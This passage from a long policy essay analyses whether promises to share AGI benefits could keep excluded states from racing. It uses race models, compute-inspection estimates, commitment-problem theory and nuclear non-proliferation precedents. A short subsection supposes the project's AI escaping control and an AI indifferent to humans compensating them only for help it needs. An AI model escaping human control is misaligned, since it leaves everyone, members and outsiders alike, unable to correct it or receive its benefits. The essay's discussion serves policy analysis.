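- the value at which states start to rush: *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*) × *π*)
- the value at which the first state breaks even: (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*) × *π*)

The table works these out for a development cost of 10, a catastrophe costing each state 100 and an 80% chance of safety.

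| Second state's share | States rush when AGI is worth more than | First state breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 10% | 15.6 | 41.7 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 50% | They never rush | 75 |

A guaranteed share of 40% closes the region, and at half neither state gains by going first, however much AGI is worth. The share needed to close the region rises towards half as the catastrophe gets worse, and would be about 49% if each state lost 1,000 in the catastrophe.

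These are much larger shares than anyone has proposed. If the draft treaty's whole 10% reserve went to a single rival, the point at which states rush would move only from 12.5 to 15.6. Tan suggests sharing through a windfall clause, but the payment in O'Keefe and his colleagues' example was under 10% of the profit, and none of it was reserved for a rival.

An equal split would also make each state prefer that the other build the AGI, because the state that goes first pays for the development and receives no more than the other. To avoid this, the partners would have to share the costs as well as the gains, which is closer to joint membership than to a guarantee for outsiders.

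Tan's result depends on both states being equally careful, or at least believing they are. Suppose one state thinks its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with only 60%. Going first then seems to cut the expected loss from catastrophe by 20, which exceeds the development cost of 10, so the state would want to go first even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Sharing the prize doesn't remove it. With an equal split and the same numbers, going first still looks better by 10 plus a tenth of AGI's value. Such a state needs a say over its rival's safety measures or good evidence about them, and money is a poor substitute.

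How far to trust Tan's model depends partly on whether the race has already started. According to Tan, a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon examines two states deciding whether to race, and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. In Tan's model the rival is already accelerating, so restraint achieves nothing. If both are right, a guaranteed share offered before the race starts would have a weaker incentive to overcome than the same share offered later.

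### Sharing the prize and sharing the capability

In these models, a guaranteed share makes losing less bad but doesn't change a state's chance of winning. However, many of the benefits that excluded states want, such as chips, model weights and technical training, also increase what they can build. Suppose winning is worth 100, and a state with a 2% chance of winning accepts technology worth 5 that raises its chance to 10%. Under the acceptance inequality, racing was worth at most 2 to the state before and is worth up to 10 afterwards, so accepting the technology has given it a reason to leave.

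Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show that the effect can go either way. Their model has two states and three levels of technical knowledge. In each period, a state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and it can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. At the third level the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by its level of enmity, which is always less than 1.

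A lagging state waits if enmity is moderate or its technology gives it little hope of success. Sharing technology then draws it into the race, and once it has caught up, both states deploy before the technology is safe, which raises the chance of disaster. But a lagging state that is very hostile, and has a fair chance of success with its existing technology, gambles on its riskiest version because it expects to lose otherwise. Helping it catch up makes it more careful, since it can then get the same performance from a safer design. The lagging state is like a runner near the end of a race, who gives up if hopelessly behind, may cut a corner if a little way back, and has too much to lose by cheating if level.

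Most excluded states are far behind the leader, and for them the model supports sharing money or finished products but withholding the means of building a rival. China is closer behind. If an American-led project pulled steadily ahead, China might eventually be discouraged from competing, but it would first go through a stage of being desperate and still capable. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing a general policy of widening or narrowing gaps from their results. Reducing enmity is the safer recommendation, because in their model higher enmity never makes disaster less likely.

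Sharing safety knowledge can also increase the risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, they hold back. Research that cut the danger per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make disaster more likely overall, because the states would stop waiting. Further improvements would reduce the overall risk, since the states would already be deploying immediately.

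Sharing capability can also deter racing in cases where cash payments fail. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a lagging state agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares its other discoveries in return. The lagging state keeps learning, so it can resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Cash doesn't preserve that threat, so a leader that has moved far enough ahead no longer needs to pay. If the lagging state instead receives all the money in advance, it can keep the money and continue racing. The leader also shares technology it has already tested, which spares the lagging state from repeating the leader's mistakes.

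When the rewards for winning are high, this bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the other state is neither too large nor too small. A state that is too far behind can't force the leader to deal. This rules out most excluded states, which were never racing. For a state with a serious programme, the bargain conflicts with the purpose of consolidation, because the project would be helping that state remain a potential competitor.

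A negotiator can't avoid this conflict completely, but can choose benefits that reduce the loser's loss more than they raise its chance of winning. Several appear in Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall*, including early-warning systems, help with cybersecurity, and defences against missiles and biological weapons. Computing hardware could be another if its makers could build in limits that let recipients run models on it but not train large ones. Cash could also help a state race, because its government can spend it on chips if somebody will sell them.

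### What the models leave out

All of these models measure the prize as a single quantity, and those that include sharing assume the winner can divide it. Some of what governments want from AGI can't be divided, because only one country can be the strongest and a treaty can't transfer half of a decisive military advantage.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 points, of which 60 are rank and freedom from coercion and 40 are money. A rival with a 20% chance of winning, negligible racing costs and an 80% chance of being paid what it is promised would need a promise of 25 points to give up racing, which is more than 60% of the money. If its chance of winning were above 32%, even a promise of all 40 points would not be enough.

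Tan sets the second state's share near zero because he expects the winner to dominate militarily and politically as well as economically. He then proposes to raise that share with a windfall clause, which would leave the domination in place. His arithmetic is right for the part of the prize that is income. For the rest, the project would have to offer security guarantees or real influence, which Justen calls power sharing.

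Security is easier to share than supremacy, since two countries can both be safe from attack. A rival that mainly fears coercion might therefore accept an arrangement that a rival seeking supremacy would refuse. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive drives a rival, and a government may include people with each. Some governments might even prefer a disaster to the other side's victory. Armstrong and colleagues exclude such cases, where enmity is above 1, from their model.

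The other large omission is disagreement about the odds of winning. If two states agree that one has an 80% chance and the other 20%, then an 80–20 division leaves neither worse off than racing, and both avoid the expense and danger of the race. But if the leader believes its chance is 90% and the rival believes its own is 30%, they expect a total of 120 from a prize worth 100, and no division satisfies both unless avoiding the race is worth at least 20 to them combined.

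Both sides have reasons to be overconfident. Each knows about its own secret projects but not the other's, and officials who run a programme are unlikely to tell their leaders that it will fail. A state could correct its rival's estimate by revealing what it has built, but that might give away the advance behind its good chances. It also has a motive to exaggerate, because a better chance of winning justifies a larger share. The public-information version of the race model leaves out these problems by assuming that every team knows how capable the others are.

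A government that doubts AGI will be worth much places a low value on both a promised share and the chance to win a race. Racing would cost it just as much, so it should be willing to accept a small share at first. But if it later comes to believe that AGI is near and enormously valuable, the cost of racing will look small by comparison, and a share that once seemed generous may no longer keep it in the agreement.

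### Cheating after acceptance

A state can also accept the bargain, collect the benefits and secretly break the conditions. Cheating is unattractive only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by what the state would then lose, is greater than what it would gain.

Suppose a state's benefits are worth 4, and a secret programme costing 1 would give it a 3% chance at the prize of 100, for a net gain of 2. If the only penalty is losing the benefits, the project must catch it more than half the time to deter it. If the state would also face a trade ban costing it another 4, the chance of detection only has to exceed 25%. A stronger state might have a 10% chance at the prize from a secret programme costing 2, for a net gain of 8. Losing the benefits and facing the ban would also cost it 8, so even certain detection would barely deter it. The project would need to offer larger benefits, impose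 larger penalties, or find the programme early enough to stop it.

#### What inspectors would have to find

Large training runs are the easiest breach to detect because they need so much hardware. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, would occupy roughly 116,000 such chips for 100 days, and the chips alone would draw about 80 megawatts. A real run would need more chips, since they never work at full speed for long. Inspectors could look for chip purchases and electricity use on that scale. But a state could make a run harder to detect by using a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, and better methods would reduce the computation it needed.

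Tan lists monitoring of computing hardware, independent safety audits and rules that models must be open to examination. He expects monitoring to calm a race in its early stages, since a leader that knows its rival is years away can be careful. Near the end it could have the opposite effect, because a state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a share of the benefits, so that the state about to lose has a reason to wait.

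Stealing a model's weights leaves much less evidence than training a model, because running one takes far fewer chips. The project would have to detect the intrusion into its systems and then prove who was responsible. Withdrawing hosted access would be a weak punishment for a state that could run the model itself. The state would still care about payments and trade, but preventing theft matters more than any penalty. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, is an intermediate case, because a state that loses access can no longer collect those answers.

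Free-riding is the least visible of all. A state might keep its own promise not to train large models but do nothing about smugglers who move chips through its ports, or about foreign companies that rent its data centres. Its inspectors would fail to find anything. A state could also refuse to join and still enjoy the safety produced by other states' restraint. The model of the windfall clause avoids this second problem by making the pledge binding only when every competitor has signed. Applied to nearly 200 countries, that rule would let one holdout block the agreement, so it would make sense only for the few states able to train frontier models.

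Stafford and Trager find that their exchange of technology for restraint can survive even when neither side can fully observe the other. They point out that a leader can hide a discovery from its partner only until it starts making money from the discovery, because a new product would reveal it.

#### Withdrawal in steps

The draft treaty's single penalty, full expulsion with a trade ban, has weaknesses that a graduated scale would reduce.

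Members would hesitate to expel a state for a minor breach, and a state that knew this could commit minor breaches freely. An expelled state would have no share left to lose, so its best course might be to race openly. Even if inspectors had only a 5% chance each year of wrongly accusing an honest state, that state would have about a 40% chance of at least one false accusation within ten years. A government that expected to lose its whole share over a single error would value the promise less from the beginning.

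Access to models is easy to withdraw gradually, since an owner can slow the service or substitute a weaker model. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also mentions closer monitoring and limits on how many copies can run at once. Justen presents such limits as ways of deciding what to share at the start, but the project could also tighten them after a state's breach and relax them once the state had remedied it. It could likewise withhold payments after a breach and release them later.

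A state may accept a small penalty if it expects to gain more by cheating. If the first step removed a fifth of the benefits in the earlier example, the state would lose 0.8, less than the 2 it could gain from a secret programme. A slow procedure would also be useless against a training run that takes 100 days. So the penalty should depend on the breach. Late reports or a refused inspection could lead to slower service. For an oversized training run, the project would need to suspend all benefits at once and restore them only after inspectors had confirmed that the state had destroyed the model.

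Justen also proposes that both sides begin with small, reversible commitments. China might stop its frontier programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. This would also shorten the time China needed to cheat, so inspectors would have to keep watching the idle data centres for as long as the agreement lasted.

#### If every state receives a share regardless

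The threat of losing its share can deter a state from cheating only if the project can withdraw that share. If the project used something like a universal trust that paid every country, even those that cheated, only the trade ban or some other punishment would deter cheating.

Unconditional payments still have the effect that the race models describe. In Tan's model, the second state gets its share even though it raced and lost, so the payment insures it against losing. The draft treaty instead rewards states for not racing, and the same sum does more to discourage a state from entering when it is paid this way. The table compares the two payments for a state with a 20% chance of winning a prize of 100, ignoring the cost of racing and assuming that everyone pays.

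| Arrangement | Value of racing | Value of not racing | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The loser gets 10 whether or not it raced | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| A state gets 10 only if it didn't race | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A state gets 10 if it didn't race, or 3 if it raced and lost | 21.8 | 10 | 11.8 |

The reward does nothing for a state that has already decided to race, but insurance gives such a state less reason to cut corners. A project might therefore accept the slightly weaker incentive in the last row, particularly if it doubted that every rival would sign. Dennis and colleagues describe tying access to compliance with safety rules as a way to draw states into international cooperation. That approach could apply to the larger, conditional part. The smaller part could consist of goods that the project would find hard to withhold from anyone, such as medicines.

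## Why the promise may fail once the project has the capability

An excluded state that stops its own programme has to guess how likely the project is to share the promised benefits later. Much of the doubt comes from a commitment problem, in which a bargain that suits both sides today fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

### How a shift in power undoes a bargain

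The classic analysis comes from the study of war. War destroys resources, so some peaceful division of whatever the states are fighting over should leave both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains how rational states can fail to agree on such a division even when they know each other's strength and aims perfectly.

In his model, one state demands a division of the stakes in every period, and the other accepts it or fights. Both know that the first state is about to become stronger. Once it has, it will demand as much as the other would concede to avoid a war. It can promise today to ask for less, but no court or police force above the states can hold it to that. The most it can credibly offer is all of the current period's stakes. If the other state expects to lose more than that later, its best choice is to attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

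In this model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it fears invasion or because any state is unusually greedy. Fearon's historical example is Russia before the First World War. Austria-Hungary feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and endanger its empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once it was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a somewhat more aggressive policy, so Russia would have drifted into one whatever its original intentions. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

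Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that bargaining generally breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100 a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 80, so each expects 40 a year from a war today. The table shows what happens if one state is about to become stronger and both care almost entirely about the long run.

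| Rising state's later chance of winning a war | What it could then get by fighting | The most it can credibly leave the other state | Does the other state do better by fighting now, for 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 52 | No |
| 75% | 60 | 40 | It makes no difference |
| 80% | 64 | 36 | Yes |
| 100% | 80 | 20 | Yes |

Even in the last row, the weaker state gets 20 because the stronger one would rather concede that much than bear the losses of a war. A project with superintelligence might not face those losses. *thoughts on agi and world government* speculates that such a project could disarm other military powers without bloodshed, automate more than 99% of the economy and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. If the project could disarm a rival at no loss to itself, it would have no material reason to leave that rival anything.

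For an excluded state, fighting now could mean racing, sabotage or an attack on data centres. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A promise that nobody believes could therefore fail early, when a rival refuses it or attacks. Most excluded states lack these options. They would accept the promise because they would lose little by doing so, and would find out afterwards whether it was kept.

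### What outsiders can withhold, before and after

Forethought lists threats that other countries could use to push the United States into a multilateral project instead of a national one. Excluded states could use the same threats to get benefits, but each threat works only if the project needs or fears something.

| What outsiders can do now | Why it may count for less once the project is far ahead | What could keep it effective |
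|---|---|---|
| Refuse to supply chips or chip-making machines | The project already has its data centres, and its AI may help to design substitutes | Chip factories take years to build, and the project may want many more chips |
| Ban their citizens from working on the project | AI systems do most of the research | AI turns out to need human experts for longer than expected |
| Close their markets to its products | A country whose AI can make nearly everything needs fewer foreign customers | The project needs minerals or other resources found abroad |
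| Build a rival project, or buy up chips | The rival is too far behind to worry anyone | The project's lead is short |
| Launch cyber attacks or strikes on data centres | The project has better defences and can retaliate harder | The attacker has nuclear weapons that the project can't neutralise |

States that supply the chip industry would probably keep their leverage longest, but Forethought would make most of them founding members. That would help the Netherlands and Japan but weaken the states still outside. *thoughts on agi and world government* similarly argues that military threats and chip embargoes are less likely to force concessions from a consortium, because it has more military power, could contain the whole chip supply chain and has fewer potential adversaries.

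Forethought also thinks that threats made in advance needn't be very credible, because its proposal would ask so little of the United States. Outsiders can therefore probably get a modest promise in writing while the project is still weak, but that doesn't help them collect what they were promised.

A project that broke its promise would probably do so gradually, without announcing it. Powell describes another model of Fearon's, in which states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. As long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the states never fight. The stronger side makes one demand after another, and each leaves the other side no worse off than a war would. A left-out state's idle AI programme resembles such territory, because a state that gives up its researchers and data centres has less to bargain with next time. It might accept slower access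 to the models one year, a smaller dividend the next and new conditions the year after, since no single change would be worth a confrontation.

Under Forethought's draft, the interim terms would expire soon after AGI, so states would renegotiate when outsiders' leverage would probably be near its lowest. There is a sensible reason to delay permanent terms, since nobody knows how to design institutions for a world with superintelligence, and advice from such systems might help.

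### Bargaining before anyone has won

Rivals have a strong reason to settle while they don't know who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the United States and China could agree that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

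The argument assumes that the first part of the prize matters more than the rest. This can be modeled simply by valuing a share at its square root. A guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.20, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20 × √1, or 0.20. A guaranteed 4% is also worth 0.20, so the rival would prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to the gamble.

The leader also gains from certainty. With an 80% chance of winning, it values the race at 0.80, the same as a guaranteed 64% share. It would therefore give up as much as 36% to avoid the gamble, so any share for the rival between 4% and 36% suits both. The table repeats the calculation for other odds, ignoring the costs of racing.

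| Rival's chance of winning | Smallest guaranteed share the rival would accept | Largest share the leader would offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2% |

The roughly 1% of equity that Forethought's draft would give China could satisfy a rival with a 10% chance of winning, but not one with a 20% chance. The leader's best offer also shrinks as its lead grows, so the opportunity for a deal narrows with every sign that one side is pulling ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that treaties can take years to negotiate, and that AI might not speed this up much. They make the same argument about domestic politics. Almost everyone might agree now that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who come to expect that AI will give them such power will have less reason to agree.

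These figures depend heavily on how much governments dislike risk. If governments valued every part of the prize equally, only the costs and dangers of racing would leave room for a deal. Wealthy people seem to dislike risk, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis that assume more risk aversion than a square-root utility function does. But those guidelines concern individuals' incomes. A government that wants to be the strongest in the world may see second place as little better than last, and so prefer to gamble on winning the race.

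#### Why the deal still needs an enforcer

Both sides have a reason to sign while they are uncertain who will win, but that uncertainty is gone by the time the winner has to share. Suppose the leader wins after promising the rival 20%. Keeping everything is worth 1 to the leader, and keeping 80% is worth about 0.89. The leader no longer faces a gamble, so it gains nothing more from the insurance that made the deal attractive. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the winner would have no incentive left to share power.

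A benefit-sharing guarantee is like an insurance contract, in that either side may later want to back out. A homeowner whose house hasn't burned down would like the premiums back, and the insurer would rather not pay for a house that has. Both keep to the contract because a court can force them to. But the winner of a race to superintelligence might be too powerful for any court to force it to share the benefits.

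*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes two kinds of commitment device. A "soft" one changes the incentives, for instance by adding a penalty, and a "hard" one removes the option of breaking the promise. To work, a penalty would have to take at least as much from the winner as the fifth of the prize that the winner was withholding. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when governments believe their survival is at stake.

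*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models humans who depend on more capable AI systems, but its reasoning about unequal partners also applies to excluded states and the project. The terms of a commitment device are bargained over, so they reflect who was strong when it was made. The device is most likely to work if the weaker side sets it up while it still has leverage, and it must also bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it.

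### Four ways the promise could fail

#### The leaders no longer want to pay

In the simplest case, the people who made the promise change their minds because nothing forces them to keep it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The paper describes a "power shift problem", in which a government's behavior while other countries can hurt it reveals little about how it would behave if they couldn't.

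Better drafting would help only a little, because words alone can't attach serious consequences to an open breach. Forethought's draft doesn't list the size of the profit payout or the price of access among its major decisions, so the United States could apparently set both alone with its 52% of the votes. A tighter text could specify a formula and who applies it, and define vague phrases such as "a fair share". The project would then have to break the treaty openly instead of interpreting it narrowly.

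#### Somebody else takes over

The promise may also fail if new leaders have different aims, or if power changes the aims of the leaders who made it. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift problem".

*thoughts on agi and world government* offers a very simple model of the danger that leaders take over the project. It assumes a 20% chance at any time that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If leaders of four countries would all have to conspire to take over the project, the chance that all four have such impulses is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If one country controls the project, the chance is 20% for a single leader and 67% for at least one of five successive leaders.

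The four-country figure is probably far too low, because it was calculated as if the countries were independent. Allies influence one another's politics, and a recession or a war can bring similar leaders to power in several countries at once. A benefit-sharing promise could also fail without any country becoming autocratic, since a democratic government may have won office by promising to stop sending money abroad.

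Treaties normally bind later governments, and the text could require a long notice period and a large majority before a government withdrew. These terms would slow an elected government that disliked the arrangement, but they would do almost nothing against a faction that had seized the project by force.

#### Domestic law and politics get in the way

Leaders may sincerely want to pay but be unable to. Powell mentions that one Congress can't bind another as a reason bargains fail within a country. American law also forbids spending public money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so a payment from the federal budget would need lawmakers' support year after year. Access is similarly fragile, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed.

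Powell's model of domestic politics, which he uses to explain war, also explains why a government might break a benefit-sharing promise that is good for its own country. Suppose the ruling party gets 80% of what the country has and its opponents get 20%. If the party keeps the promise, the country has 100 units and the party has a 50% chance of staying in office. Breaking the promise is popular and raises that chance to 70%, but the country loses 10 units through reduced cooperation. The party can therefore expect 55.8 units if it breaks the promise and 50 if it keeps it.

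- If the party keeps the promise, it expects 100 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 50.
- If it breaks the promise, it expects 90 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = about 56.

The ruling party breaks its promise and the country loses. The opposition could prevent this by guaranteeing it a fair share whoever wins the election, but the opposition cannot make that guarantee binding either.

Drafting could reduce this kind of failure more than the other three. If the project paid recipients directly from its own income, for example, the money would never enter a national budget and no legislature would have to vote for it each year. Lawmakers could still intervene, but their inaction alone would not stop the payments.

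#### The AI escapes control

The project could also lose control of its own systems, and then nobody could deliver the promised benefits. The project's leaders might be willing to share but have nothing to share, so this isn't a commitment problem. The members would lose everything too. People might then be in the situation modeled in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, where an AI that doesn't care about humans compensates them only for help that it can't get from anyone else.

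A treaty can't make the AI obey, but it could require tests before deployment, as Forethought's draft does, or give outsiders some information about the results. Excluded states have an unusual stake in the risk that the AI won't obey, because their restraint is supposed to reduce that risk by giving the project more time. If they race, they make it less likely that anyone will be able to share the benefits with them.

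#### Putting the risks together

Suppose an outsider estimates an 85% chance that the project's leaders will stay willing to pay, a 90% chance that no hostile government or faction will take over, a 90% chance that domestic politics will allow payment, and a 95% chance that the AI will stay under control. If these are independent, the chance of payment is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 65%. A rival that would have accepted a guaranteed 14% of the prize would then want a promise of about 21%. A treaty that completely removed the domestic obstacles would raise the chance of payment to about 73% and lower the share the rival wants to about 19%.

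The inputs are invented, and a pessimist could easily set the first one at 30%. But careful drafting of the guarantee helps most with the obstacle that is easiest to imagine, which may also be the least important.

### Why the project might pay anyway

#### Because paying would be cheap

Sharing might be a small sacrifice for a successful project. If satisfaction is the square root of income, giving away 1 lowers satisfaction by 0.41 when income is 2, but by 0.05 when income is 100. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine economic growth so great that each person could have thousands of AI and robot assistants. They argue that governments expecting such growth should care more about increasing the total than about getting a slightly larger share of it.

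The project is most likely to keep promises of a fixed sum or a small percentage. If it owes 20% of everything, the amount it owes grows as fast as its income. It is also more likely to share medicines and money than things whose value depends on having more than others, such as military strength or territory in space. Its leaders would also have to believe that recipients couldn't use the benefits against them.

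Rapid growth would make the promised payments easier for the project to afford, but it would also make financial penalties for breaking the promise less of a deterrent. Patell and Guest point out that sums that seem enormous today might seem trivial after such growth. A $100 billion deposit that the project would forfeit for cheating might deter it now but not in ten years.

Being able to afford the benefits also doesn't give the project a reason to provide them. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and most have never met it, although they could afford to. Powell's model adds a further difficulty, which is that attacking once can cost less than paying every year to keep the peace. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.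 Similarly, if a project spent 5 units a year on benefits and inspections, it could conclude that disabling its rivals' programmes once, for 40 units, would pay for itself after eight years.

#### Because its reputation still matters

A project that cheats outsiders might alarm the members whose factories, money and votes it needs, because they could conclude that they would be cheated next. A government's own citizens might also object to a broken promise, and Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which found that such disapproval can make assurances credible.

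They doubt, however, that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States benefited. Other countries normally punish a state for breaking its word by treating it worse in later dealings, which works only if the state still needs those dealings. Fearon makes a related point with two gunslingers, who can't learn to cooperate through repeated encounters because the loser of the first one is dead. An excluded state that stops receiving dividends still exists, so it is better off than the dead gunslinger, but only while it has the means to respond.

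Members would also profit from breaking the promise. If Forethought's project made $1 trillion a year and cancelled the 10% reserve, the money would go to the other shareholders. If all the remaining shares had been sold, the United States would receive about $58 billion more a year and the eight smaller founders about $17 billion more between them. Reputation would restrain the project only if members valued their own security above these gains and could still withhold something that the project couldn't get elsewhere. In the model of humans and AI systems, dependence similarly protects a supplier only if nobody can undercut it. ASML might meet this condition for some years, but a member that contributes only money would not.

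Each member might also wait for another to object. A government that defends the excluded states risks a quarrel with Washington, while every member that dislikes the breach benefits if the objection succeeds.

#### Because its leaders value keeping their word

Some leaders would share the benefits because they had promised to, or because they thought it fair. Economic models tend to leave this out, but governments sometimes honour agreements they could profitably break. Patell and Guest also think a dominant United States would lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could prosper and be admired, although they think this is probably not enough on its own.

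Honest leaders would find it hard to prove their good faith in advance. They might try by paying other states generously before the project reaches AGI. But an aggressive leadership that expected to dominate the world would also gain from keeping rivals calm. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, it would gain more than an honest leadership, so it would be willing to pay at least as much. Outsiders should welcome the early money but not treat it as evidence of good character. Relying on the leaders' character therefore works only if they are honest and remain in office, and if outsiders have some other way of recognising that honesty.

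#### Because its advantage is slow, partial or uncertain

The commitment problem depends on how far and how fast power shifts. In the example of two equally strong states, the bargain survives if the rising state's chance of winning a war grows by less than 25 percentage points. Outsiders with secure nuclear weapons, or suppliers that the project can't replace, might keep the increase below that level. Patell and Guest think it unclear whether AI could give any country the power to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, and cite researchers who consider it unlikely.

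Doubt also makes reassurance easier. A rival might see a 50% chance that such dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 50% chance that it would then abuse it. The combined chance of abuse is 12.5%. Assurances that halved the last of the three chances would lower the combined chance to about 6%, which might be enough to keep the rival from doing something drastic. The assurances would also need to last only until the rival caught up.

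A slow shift leaves time to compensate the rival in advance. In the last row of the table, the rising state eventually becomes certain to win a war and can credibly leave its rival only 20. If the change takes six years, the rival receives the full 100 in each of them, and each year counts for 5% less than the one before, the whole bargain is worth about 41 to the rival, slightly more than the 40 it expects from fighting now. But no leader is likely to hand over everything for six years, and AI makes this harder because most of the gains would arrive only after the shift.

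Under Forethought's plan, the decisive lead that would let the project pause safely would also make it harder for outsiders to enforce the promise with threats. They would then depend more on the project's leaders being honest, rich enough not to mind sharing, or worried about their allies.

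## How earlier exchanges of restraint for benefits turned out

Since the 1950s, many governments have accepted limits or handed over something valuable in return for a share in a technology that a few states controlled. The clearest examples involve nuclear energy, communications satellites, deep-sea mining and pandemic vaccines. None of these bargains concerned AI or involved a project as powerful as one that would build AGI. But in each case the balance of bargaining power changed after the parties had agreed, so the bargains help test the theory of broken promises.

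### Nuclear energy in return for not building weapons

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the United Nations in December 1953. Other countries would get help with reactors, fuel and training, and in return would accept checks that they weren't using any of it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to carry out the checks and provide some of the help. The United States and the Soviet Union, competing for influence, supplied research reactors to dozens of countries.

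The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange general. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to make or acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article V promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. No member ever received one, because governments lost interest. The negotiators couldn't know which benefits would matter later, and Forethought's draft treaty has the same difficulty with its "newly-valuable resources".

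Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have received much less than its language suggests. About two dozen of the 186 members without nuclear weapons run nuclear power stations, most of which they bought on commercial terms. For the rest, the main benefit is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which funds work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control. In the early 2020s, its voluntary fund had a target of about €90 million a year for roughly 150 countries, or about €600,000 each. This help is useful, but it is a small return for permanently giving up nuclear weapons.

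#### How the suppliers narrowed the offer

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, so enrichment is the most valuable part of nuclear technology and the most dangerous to share.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India hadn't signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the test alarmed the countries that exported nuclear technology, and they began meeting in London to coordinate their rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines, published in 1978, called for restraint in exporting enrichment plants and plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed refusing to sell either kind to any country that didn't already have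 a full-scale working plant. The group adopted a milder rule in 2011, under which buyers must meet a list of conditions and suppliers should transfer enrichment equipment in a form that the buyer can't copy, often called a "black box". Much like hosted access to an AI model, this lets the recipient use the technology without learning to reproduce it.

Many developing countries objected that the suppliers were rewriting Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without them. The suppliers could reply that "the fullest possible exchange" had never specified enrichment plants. This wording was loose enough for them to withhold the treaty's most valuable benefit without breaking it. Today only about half a dozen members without nuclear weapons have enrichment plants.

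In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full inspections. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested more weapons in 1998, but the United States pushed for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner and a customer. Countries that had kept the treaty's conditions for decades then saw a country that had rejected them get many of the same benefits. A consolidated AI project could be similarly tempted to make an exception for a useful state that hadn't met its conditions.

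#### Two narrower deals

Two bargains with single countries came closer to a benefit-sharing guarantee because they named specific benefits. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. In return, an American-led group would build it two reactors by a target date of 2003 and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime. The oil often arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for a reactor only in August 2002. Two months later the United States said that North Korea had a secret enrichment programme. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Each side had some grounds for accusing the other of cheating.

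Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. The withdrawal is an unusually clear example of reneging after a change of government, since neither the balance of power nor Iran's compliance had changed much. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites.

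#### Whether the help encouraged weapons programmes

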